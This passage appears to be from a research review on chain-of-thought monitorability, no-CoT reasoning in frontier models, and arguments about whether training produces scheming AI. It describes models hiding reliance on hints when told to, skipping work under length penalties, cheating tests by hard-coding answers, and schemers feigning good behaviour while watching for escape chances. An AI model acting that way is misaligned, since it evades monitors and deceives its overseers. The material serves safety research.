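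A likelier explanation is that Lewis-Lim and colleagues got their shortest chains by requesting them in the prompt. The L1 method trains one model to follow a target length given in the prompt, and they tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Each model's weights were the same at every target, so the extra loss of acknowledgements at 512 tokens came from the request for a short chain. The prompt in the retest set no target, so a model could write as much about the hint as it had learned to. It may therefore be the short target, rather than training for brevity, that removes acknowledgements. Testing this would require giving the same hints to one penalised model with and without a short target.

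Earlier results are also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Max Kaufmann's group predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks, while MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from penalising word count. In MacDermott's experiment, some models learned to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because written Chinese does not put spaces between words.

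### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for something else: how much a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a is the observer's accuracy, their measure is

$$\frac{a_{\text{with chain}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

If reading the chain raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, the score is 0.14/0.40, or 35%. The models scored 30% to 38% before training and significantly lower afterwards in 11 of 15 settings.

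The main reason was that the models had become less consistent. If a model answers yes to the same question only 60% of the time, no explanation can help an observer predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy. Before training, one model based almost every decision in a diabetes task on the patient's glucose level. After training, it still named glucose as the main risk in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, and the measure fell from 77% to 12%. Across all 15 settings, changes in the measure correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length.

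Shortening chains does not by itself cause this loss. The Kimi penalty cut one model's chains by 65% while the measure rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The baseline is the models before any of this training, so some of the inconsistency may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than from the penalties.

### Learned shortcuts

A model can also save tokens by doing less of the work. Arora and Zanette counted words such as "verify" and "wait" in answers to the harder problems. With α = 0.4, signs of checking fell from 4.6 to 1.2 per answer, backtracking from 19.1 to 6.4, and exploration of alternatives from 6.3 to 2.1. Much of the decline is because the answers were 59% shorter. Per 1,000 tokens, backtracking and exploration fell by a little under a fifth, but checking fell by more than a third, from about 1.1 to 0.7.

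The researchers who ran the retest found a similar change outside mathematics. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling mistakes. The original model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training on mathematics with α = 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of its failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at once and found no mistakes. With about 100 attempts per model, the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. When the prompt asked for a step-by-step check, the trained model went back to the word-by-word method, so it could still use that method but had stopped doing so by default.

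No penalty applied during the spelling test. The model's preference for quick methods came from reward pressure on mathematics and carried over to spelling, where those methods did harm. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell whether this preference came from a past penalty or from a bias of the optimiser.

In a programming task, the researchers asked models to make a small change to a file and output the complete result. Penalised models often made the change correctly and then stopped before copying out the rest. When the researchers reordered the file so that a later part also needed changing, performance recovered fully, which suggests that the models skipped only what they could treat as copying. A language model that read the chains of thought could not detect that the final answer would be incomplete, because the chains did not mention the decision to stop early.

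## Measurements of unwritten reasoning in frontier models

Researchers measure how much a language model can work out without writing down its reasoning by asking it a question and requiring an immediate answer. If the answer is a word or a short number, nearly all of the computation has to fit within the network's layers.

Such a test measures whether a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. The model may still write it out when allowed to, so a high score shows only how much written reasoning a speed prior could remove.

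### Mathematics without working

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave models 907 mostly easy competition problems. Each prompt told the model to answer with only the final number and included ten solved examples in that format. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right.

Greenblatt built this set because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorised the answers to better-known competitions, where it got 80% to 90% of problems right without reasoning, regardless of difficulty. On the new set, its success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. Some memorisation is still possible, since most of the problems have probably appeared online.

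Greenblatt then placed meaningless text between the question and the answer. Either a count to 300 or 300 words of placeholder Latin raised the score to 51%. Stating the problem five times also raised it to 51%, a gain of about 54 problems. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler tokens than without them. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the first model to gain measurably in Greenblatt's tests.

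The gains were often larger on generated arithmetic, where each problem combined six to eight whole numbers:

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

Repeating the problem worked at least as well as adding filler numbers, although only the filler prompt told the model that it had extra space to process the problem. That wording therefore probably did not cause the gain. *Reading Between the Dots* gives more direct evidence from two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the researchers moved the internal states stored at the filler positions from one example to another, the answers moved with them, so the models were using those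 positions to compute.

Filler tokens let a network do more computation in parallel but, as the theory of pause tokens shows, no more steps in sequence. Greenblatt compared each model with itself, so neither extra layers nor new knowledge can explain the gains. The gains show that a network can have unused capacity even when it fails a question. The older models did not benefit, but this looks more like a gap in their training than a limit of the architecture, since they could probably have passed information through filler positions too.

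In any of these measurements, a low score on one prompt may be poor evidence of what a model can compute. Repeating the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score by 15 points, while counting lowered it by 21, though the network had the same layers throughout.

### Chains of facts

To answer "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, published in January 2026, Greenblatt tested whether models could answer such questions immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

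If every step succeeded independently with the same probability q, a two-step score of 60% would mean q² = 0.6, giving an expected three-step score of q³ = 46%. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives an expected three-step score of 17%. Both models scored below these values, which could be due to a shortage of layers or to harder facts in the three-step questions.

Opus 4 also did better than the newer Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 led in mathematics, 45% to 37%. Unwritten reasoning is evidently not a single ability determined by one factor such as depth.

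An earlier experiment shows that a model's ability to combine facts without writing out its reasoning can depend heavily on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so they could not have seen the combined answers before. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. These networks therefore had enough layers for at least some two-step questions, so their failures on invented pairs do not establish an architectural limit on two-step reasoning.

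### Difficulty in human minutes

Researchers often summarise these scores as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. They fit a curve of the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where p is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

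Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published in June 2026, put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without written reasoning at about three minutes. The frontier time horizon had doubled about every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). On that trend, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028.

GPT-6 Astra passed this forecast within months. When researchers ran most of the same tests on it in September, as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes, it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37. A selection:

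| Test, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| School examinations, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra did so well that the tests could no longer measure its horizon reliably. The short-answer tests alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. Excluding the ones Astra had nearly mastered lowered it to 9.2 minutes. For their main estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This gave 18.7 minutes, and they settled on a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes.

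The assumption matters a lot because the curve, with h = 18.7 minutes and the fitted b of 0.554, still predicts success on about 20% of four-hour tasks, although the researchers had assumed zero. The same curve predicts at least 80% success only on tasks of up to 1.5 minutes, so a 19-minute horizon does not mean that Astra can reliably complete tasks that take humans 19 minutes without writing out its reasoning.

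At the old rate of doubling, the horizon would have taken roughly 2.4 to 3.8 years to grow from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40. However, the confidence intervals overlap, at 0.8 to 62 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 8 to 60 minutes for Astra. The scores on individual tests are better evidence of a jump than the two horizons are. Those scores are not perfectly comparable either, because the researchers gave Astra a stronger instruction to answer without planning, though they do not think this materially affected the results.

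Filler also helped Astra on competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its score by 12.4 points and counting to 1,000 raised it by 11.6. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) gives the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times indicate how difficult the problems were, not how long Astra spent on them. The technical report behind the findings, *Evidence & Trends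 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some of the changes were faster than AISI had expected.

### What a monitor can still read

A model's ability to work silently is a problem for oversight only if its chain of thought becomes less informative. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), measured this at OpenAI. A monitor read the chain of thought and predicted something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it had cheated on an impossible programming task. Their score is

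$$\text{monitorability}=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that detects 80% of cheating and correctly clears 95% of honest work scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25.

In some tests, nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the matching answers. Guan and colleagues give a monitor a perfect detection score if it flags at least that share of the matching answers. This standard is lenient, because if the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise answered as it did without the hint, the hint caused 94% of the matching answers.

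Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Some of the evidence comes from running the same model at different reasoning-effort settings, which kept the architecture and training constant. The result agrees with the earlier finding that asking for a very short chain can remove acknowledgements of misleading remarks.

Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale they studied. This is evidence against a strong general tendency for reinforcement learning to push reasoning out of the text, at least with the rewards OpenAI was using. When they deliberately put reward pressure on the chain of thought, their tests detected the damage.

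A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power overall. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a "monitorability tax". Larger models typically differ from smaller ones in both depth and knowledge, so the comparison does not show which difference lets them reach the same result with less text.

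Astra's model card, as The Stack reports, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone can't explain the decline.

### Better prediction and silent reasoning

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, and controllability, or how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should contain or leave out.

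Silent reasoning improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so this suggests that silent reasoning improves as a by-product of ordinary progress. Some architectural changes also improved silent reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and wants all leading developers to publish it for their own models.

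Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models, by contrast, could make the chain of thought more controllable. This partly conflicts with a result OpenAI published in March, in which controllability rose with model size but fell with more post-training and longer reasoning. AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting specified content on request, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

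OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies. A model that no longer needs to write down a step may omit it or may keep writing it, just as useless text persisted when training rewarded only accuracy. Only a direct test of monitorability can distinguish the two cases.

### Depth, skill or knowledge

A newer model might do better without written reasoning because it has more layers or runs the same layers several times. It might have learned to use the same number of layers better. Or it might have memorized a result that an older model had to calculate. For example, multiplying 37 by 27 takes several steps, but a model needs only one if the answer, 999, appeared often in its training data.

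Only the first explanation involves a higher architectural limit. Better use of layers could come from more training, a different reward or a change in the optimiser's biases. Extra knowledge changes which computation the question requires, and may not be evidence for or against a preference for fast computations.

A link with perplexity fits all of these explanations. Developers lower perplexity by making networks larger, which often adds layers, and by training them on more text, which adds knowledge and practice. The test scores in the table are just as ambiguous. Astra's largest gains include those on chains of look-ups and causal reasoning, as one would expect from a deeper network. But its Sudoku score rose by only six points, although hard Sudoku puzzles are a standard example of a task that needs many sequential steps.

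Public information about Astra's design does not establish why it departed so sharply from the earlier trend. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats the claim that this is a looped transformer as a rumour. A looped design could explain the departure, but even a confirmed loop count would not show how much of the gain came from the loops, because OpenAI did not release an otherwise identical Astra without them.

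Smaller looped models allow a more controlled comparison of written reasoning with computation inside the network. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested ByteDance's Ouro models, which can run with different numbers of loops on the same weights. The 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and normally runs through them four times, for an effective depth of 192. The researchers also ran it with six and eight loops.

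They gave the models questions with a suggested answer or some other decisive information in the prompt, then checked whether the chain of thought admitted relying on it. In the conditions meant to make monitoring difficult, they told the models to hide this reliance. For the 1.4-billion-parameter version, a direct instruction to conceal gave these monitorability scores:

| Subject | Four loops | Eight loops |
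|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tasks, and changes in accuracy barely correlated with changes in monitorability (−0.13). Neither weaker performance nor text length fully explained the drop.

Since the weights were identical, the extra loops must have caused the difference between the columns. But eight loops is twice the default, so some of the effect could come from running the network in an unusual way, not from depth. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the clear declines came only when the prompt asked for concealment. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor, although the models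 in those comparisons differed in training data as well as design.

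## Arguments from these priors to the motives of AI systems

A model that can reason without writing anything down could also plan that way. AI safety researchers have used simplicity, speed and salience to estimate how likely training is to produce a model with a reason to hide its plans. Most of this work is argument, with few experiments on motives themselves.

### Motives that score equally

Mallen and Shlegeris illustrate their behavioural selection model with a coding agent. The agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model that grades the work. A motive, in their sense, makes the agent favour actions it expects to produce a particular result. When those actions earn high reward, training strengthens the motive, which then has more influence on the agent's behaviour after deployment.

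Three kinds of motive can earn the highest reward, or close to it:

- A fitness-seeker aims at having training select it, or at a close cause of selection such as reward.
- A schemer wants something that its influence after deployment would help to bring about. If it wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, it has to survive training first, so it earns reward as a means to that end.
- A collection of narrow drives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, has no overall aim. The agent might want to pass tests in one setting and please the grader in another.

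The motive that developers intended, such as following instructions, often earns slightly less reward than others. If 1% of the tests are wrong and can be passed only by hard-coding the expected answer, an agent that refuses to cheat scores 99%, while agents willing to cheat can score 100%. This consistent difference in reward could eventually outweigh an initial bias toward the intended motive, provided that the agent tried cheating at all.

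When motives score equally, implicit priors decide between them. This table gives the usual conjectures.

| | Simplicity | Speed | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemer | One goal covers every situation, and many very simple goals will do | Has to work out why earning reward serves its goal | Text about scheming AI may make the strategy familiar |
| Fitness-seeker | One goal covers every situation | Skips that reasoning | Reward is prominent in training |
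| Narrow drives | Many separate rules may need more parameters | Applies each rule directly | Favours whichever cues training shows most |
| Intended motive | Depends on how complicated the developers' wishes are | Pursues the task directly | Developers' documents describe it repeatedly |

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a schemer needs some circuitry for pursuing reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If pursuing reward always serves that goal during training, the circuitry may be lost, leaving a fitness-seeker. One fitness-seeker might want reward for a whole attempt, another the best return on its current action, and a third to be deployed after training, whatever its reward. When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, the first two behave identically, so reward does not favor either one.

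Testing models before release also affects which motives survive. A reward-seeker may reveal its motive by behaving badly when a test rewards bad behaviour. A schemer has a reason to behave well during testing, because doing so helps it reach deployment. Discarding every model that fails such tests could favour schemers, unless developers can detect them.

### The simplicity case for scheming

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger treats a model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for pursuing goals, and a goal. Models that do well on hard tasks all need roughly the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ in complexity mainly because of their goals.

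An honest model has to store either the developers' goal or some reliable way of finding it. The more complicated the goal, the more the model has to store. A schemer can store the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want. This takes extra computation each time, but Hubinger argues that it requires no extra description in the weights. As the training objective becomes more complicated, the schemer should eventually be the simpler model.

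Carlsmith replies that the saving is probably tiny. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters spends at most 1% of them on 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept then takes at most

$$\frac{0.01\times10^{12}}{10{,}000}=10^6$$

parameters, or a millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to imitate it. What matters is the extra cost of turning a concept the model already has into its goal.

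One can picture that goal as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever concept is stored at a certain address. A complicated concept need not have a longer address than a simple one. The simplicity argument still has some force, because a schemer can use whichever suitable concept has the shortest address. But even with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, an address never needs more than 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a typical pointer would use at most about 50 more parameters than the shortest, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

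Whether saving 50 parameters matters depends on why training favors simplicity. If simplicity raises reward by freeing parameters for other work, saving 50 out of a trillion should make almost no difference. But under a prior that halves a solution's probability for every extra bit, saving 50 bits makes the solution about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith's figures therefore count strongly against the reward-pressure version of the argument, but much less against the training-bias version.

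Hubinger's division into parts is also open to doubt. If reasoning about how to deceive people needs its own circuitry, a schemer needs extra parameters as well as extra time. Carlsmith points out that a strong preference for simple goals also has an odd implication. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce hydrogen-maximisers even when every task was about gold coins.

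### Ten steps out of 10,000

Carlsmith weighs the parameters a schemer saves by having a simpler goal against the computation it uses on extra reasoning. In one example, a network with 1,000 layers can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence. A schemer uses at least ten of them, or 0.1% of its serial computation, to conclude that it should do well in training before it starts on the task. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. The share of computation used is at least 1,000 times the share of parameters saved, so Carlsmith tentatively thinks that speed counts against scheming more than simplicity counts for it.

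The comparison assumes that 0.1% of the steps matters more than 0.0001% of the parameters. Under Levin's complexity measure, which adds program length to the logarithm of running time, the opposite is true. Going from 9,990 steps to 10,000 adds log₂(10,000/9,990), or about 0.0014 bits. Shortening the goal by even one bit would save about 700 times as much. Carlsmith acknowledges that a bias in the optimiser could in principle favour simplicity this strongly, but sees no reason to expect it.

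How much of the network's depth ten steps would take from its other work is just as uncertain. The 10,000 steps allow ten for each layer, but a single step of reasoning might take a whole layer. Ten steps would then take up 1% of a 1,000-layer network and 10% of a 100-layer one. The loss could be close to zero if the network planned in parallel with its ordinary work or had spare layers, as some language models appear to have among their later layers.

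A model can also store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. This saves time but uses storage, so the model is at a disadvantage on simplicity rather than speed. Carlsmith notes that once a stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

The ten steps also cover only the decision to play along. A schemer has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape human control, perhaps while its developers set traps for it. If it sabotages their work, it also has to keep its cover story consistent. Carlsmith expects these tasks to be considerably harder than the initial decision, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people. But a schemer doesn't have to sabotage anything, and it can behave exactly like a reward-seeker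 until an obvious opportunity comes.

Differences this small may not affect training. In the earlier ten-to-one example, an advantage of 0.1% per update took about 2,300 updates to close the gap. An advantage of one part in a million would take about 2.3 million. Carlsmith suspects that both could be negligible next to larger influences, such as when a developer stops training or how much space a model gets for written reasoning.

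### What each route would penalise

A length penalty lowers the reward for planning only if the plan lengthens the output. Under Arora and Zanette's strongest penalty, with a spread of 1,000 tokens, writing a 20-token plan would lower the reward for a correct answer of average length by about 0.002, or 0.25%. That is more than Carlsmith's 0.1%, and it could matter over thousands of updates. But a model that made the same plan inside its layers would lose no reward. The penalty would then favour a silent schemer over one that writes out its plans, but it would not favour an honest model over a silent schemer.

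A limit on depth rules out only plans that do not fit in the layers. Judging by its mathematics results without written working, GPT-6 Astra can probably fit a short argument that scoring well now brings influence later. A long assessment of whether an escape would succeed is less likely to fit. If it doesn't fit, the model would have to write at least part of it down, where a monitor might read it. This is also why Carlsmith suggests making models plan in readable text as one way to put scheming at a greater disadvantage.

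When silent planning fits within a model's layers and does not lower its reward, only a training bias towards short computations would make that planning less likely. The experiments on depth do not establish that such a bias exists.

### Speed priors as a defence against deception

Developers might be able to strengthen a speed prior deliberately. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the fastest way to solve a problem could ever involve deception. Intuitively, it could not, because removing the deceptive planning should leave a faster program that does the same job.

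Hubinger argued otherwise in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Some tasks require learning, such as classifying images from a new set of labelled examples each time. With enough such tasks, a table of answers becomes too large, and the smallest circuit may be one that searches for a suitable model and runs it. The quickest search takes a model that is easy to find, which is probably a simple one and not necessarily the quickest to run. If that model is deceptive on even one task, a small circuit has produced deceptive behaviour. Hubinger's proof then combines the tasks into a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

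The proof assumes that the smallest circuit performs a search and that this search sometimes finds a deceptive model. One commenter doubted the first assumption, since storing a good method directly should be faster than learning it again. Another pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so the same argument would apply to any other trait. The proof shows how a problem with the inner search would carry over to the whole circuit, but gives no evidence that the problem exists.

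In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger argues that pure speed priors favour memorisation, and that even priors that only partly favour speed can lead to the wrong rule being learned. For example, in a simulation of balls bouncing in a box, the balls in the training data might mostly hit their neighbours. A program that checks only neighbouring balls for collisions is faster than one that checks every pair, but it fails once the balls mix.

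Hubinger also cites double descent, a pattern in which networks just large enough to fit their training data do worse on new data than both smaller and larger ones. Choosing the smallest network that fits would select exactly that size. A commenter objected that these experiments vary a network's width, which hardly changes how many steps it computes in sequence. Hubinger similarly concedes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so penalising depth alone might reduce performance only slightly.

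Shavit (2022), in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, combines the two priors and compares three programs:

- The honest program stores a good approximation of the training goal and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive program stores only a very simple goal. In every episode, it has to work out again what training rewards and why it should comply.
- The fast deceptive program stores the training goal, a secret goal and a test for whether training has ended.

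The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so neither prior favours it. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so the result depends on the exchange rate between bits and steps. If storing the training goal takes b bits, working it out takes t steps, and the prior charges μ bits per step, the honest program wins when

$$\mu t>b$$

For example, if storing the goal takes 1,000 bits and working it out takes 5,000 steps, the prior favors the honest program when it penalizes each step more heavily than 0.2 bits of storage. Shavit expects storing the goal to carry the smaller penalty in practice, because working out a fact also means considering many wrong candidates.

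To prevent deception, a speed prior would have to penalize running time much more heavily than Levin's measure does. If the honest program takes 10,000 steps and the deceptive one 15,000, the extra time adds only log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, to the deceptive program's score, while its shorter length saves 1,000 bits. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior favors the deceptive program even more, because it counts length twice.

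Shavit proposes training a network with only a few internal passes per action and adding more until it performs well. An honest program should then succeed before the network has enough passes to run a deceptive one, which is slower. This works only if the network cannot carry memories from one episode to the next, since it could otherwise work out a deceptive strategy once and reuse it.

### Average against worst-case speed

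Limiting the number of passes restricts the longest computation but leaves spare time on easier tasks. Suppose nine tasks need 100 steps each and a tenth needs 1,000. A network with a 1,000-step limit has 900 unused steps on each easy task. If it uses 50 of these on each easy task for deceptive planning, its longest computation is still 1,000 steps, but its average rises from 190 to 235. A preference for low average computation would therefore count against the planning, but a preference for a low maximum would not.

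*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) recommends the average-case version for this reason. A developer could implement it by penalizing each extra pass or by letting the network answer from an earlier layer. Both methods have a weakness if the network is already deceptive, because it could delay an essential part of the task to gain more time. Checks for deception would strengthen the pressure by forcing a deceptive model to use more computation to avoid them.

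A transformer's fixed depth limits the maximum serial computation it can do per token, while a length penalty on written reasoning reduces the average amount of reasoning. Hubinger considers favoring average-case speed one of the more plausible ways to avoid deception, but expects it to produce models that are honest on easy inputs and possibly still deceptive on hard ones. Hard inputs already require complicated reasoning, and deception may be the easiest way to get a good result on them. People would presumably also find the work on these inputs hardest to check.

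### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting scheming is based on the number of possible goals. An honest model needs a fairly specific goal, whereas almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well in training. More possible models are therefore schemers, and training should be more likely to produce one. Carlsmith finds a vaguer version more persuasive, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and the possibility deserves serious weight until someone shows why training would avoid it.

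*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds with a parallel argument about memorisation. If a network learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers, the functions that fit those examples and fail on nearly everything else vastly outnumber the functions that add correctly. By the counting argument, we would expect the network to fail, yet networks do learn to generalise. Training can also reach the failing solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and found them close to the networks that ordinary training reaches.

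Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of solutions does not show how probable they are. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal. If it has none, counting the goals that could fill the slot is meaningless. In their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and people later describe some of these as goals.

The usual reply is to count parameter settings instead of functions or goals. More settings implement a simple function than a complex one, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalise. It also makes the counting argument equivalent to the simplicity argument. Suppose an honest model needs 50 bits to specify its goal. A schemer can have any goal, so it needs none, but its planning takes 30 bits of extra code. Schemers are then about a million (2^20) times as likely. If the planning takes 70 bits, honest models are about a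 million times as likely. Nobody has measured how many bits the goal or the planning takes in a real network.

In the discussion that followed, Belrose objected that deep learning does not search over programs of different lengths, since it adjusts the parameters of a circuit with fixed size and running time. Hubinger answered that the same analysis works for algorithms of fixed size. The volume argument supports Hubinger on this point, but its proponents still have to show that schemers fill more of parameter space than honest models do.

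Belrose and Pope also argue against scheming on the grounds that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. But much of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers, and recent language models can reason through several steps without writing them down. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. Training can overcome this tendency when the reward requires it, as it did for the transformers that learned parity.

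Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Carlsmith had put it at about 25% for goal-directed AI systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with baseline methods. Belrose and Pope's estimate relies on their confidence that training has helpful biases, while Carlsmith's relies on uncertainty about what those biases are.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the chance that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. The problem has no single answer unless the method of choosing the line is specified. In the same way,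 the share of goals that lead to scheming depends on how training selects among them.

A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any distribution not designed to favour them. The essay's author answered with an example from biology. Few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs because they are useful. A trait can therefore be rare among the possibilities but common among the results of selection. The example does not settle whether training AI systems selects for safe motives or only for behaviour that scores well.

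### Salience and the intended goal

Developers now train models on long documents describing the behaviour they want, and pretraining text is full of people being helpful and keeping promises. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that this training data could give intended motives a high prior. Baines and colleagues' charter experiment supports this mechanism.

Carlsmith points out that salience would favour reward too. Reward is central to training, so a model that learns how training works will represent reward prominently. Salience may therefore make both the intended goal and reward more likely than an unrelated goal such as maximising hydrogen, but it distinguishes much less between an instruction-follower and a reward-seeker. A flawed reward would then favour the reward-seeker, and the charter experiment suggests that even a few contrary examples can outweigh salience.

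Scheming can become salient as well. Carlsmith found in 2023 that GPT-4 could explain deceptive alignment, a common name for scheming. A model trained on text about the strategy does not have to invent it, so it needs less computation and is more likely to try scheming at some point.

The order in which a model learns things may matter as much as their prominence. A commenter under *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argued that a model can adopt the intended goal as soon as it understands it, but that to become a schemer instead, it must have a long-term goal and understand its own situation by about the same time. Hubinger thinks a model can become a schemer more easily than this suggests. A model that wants gold coins in the current episode needs only to start wanting them indefinitely, and its ability to plan will then lead it to do whatever training rewards. Adopting the developers'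 goal may take many small corrections, because each mistake about what they want lowers the model's reward.

During pretraining, before reinforcement learning on long tasks, today's language models learn a great deal about what people want, which favours the commenter's account. But the pretraining text also describes how developers train, test and deploy AI systems, so a model may understand its situation early too.

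## Designing an experiment that separates the three routes

The arguments about scheming depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Shlegeris has suggested breaking the question of what AI systems will want into smaller ones, including how strong the speed prior is. In the research agenda *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, Tan asks which policy a language model learns by default when several achieve a similar loss. Tan proposes training a model on a narrow signal, testing it for a broader trait, and checking how interventions such as filtering the pretraining data change the result. A commenter doubted that "inductive bias", which usually refers to low-level preferences, could explain anything like scheming. Tan agreed and wants to study high-level traits directly.

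Related open problems in the agenda of AISI's *Learning Theory* include which choices of optimiser and architecture bias training towards helpful or deceptive behaviour, which training conditions reliably lead to a particular solution, and how much the solution depends on the random initial weights.

### Two ways to sort a list

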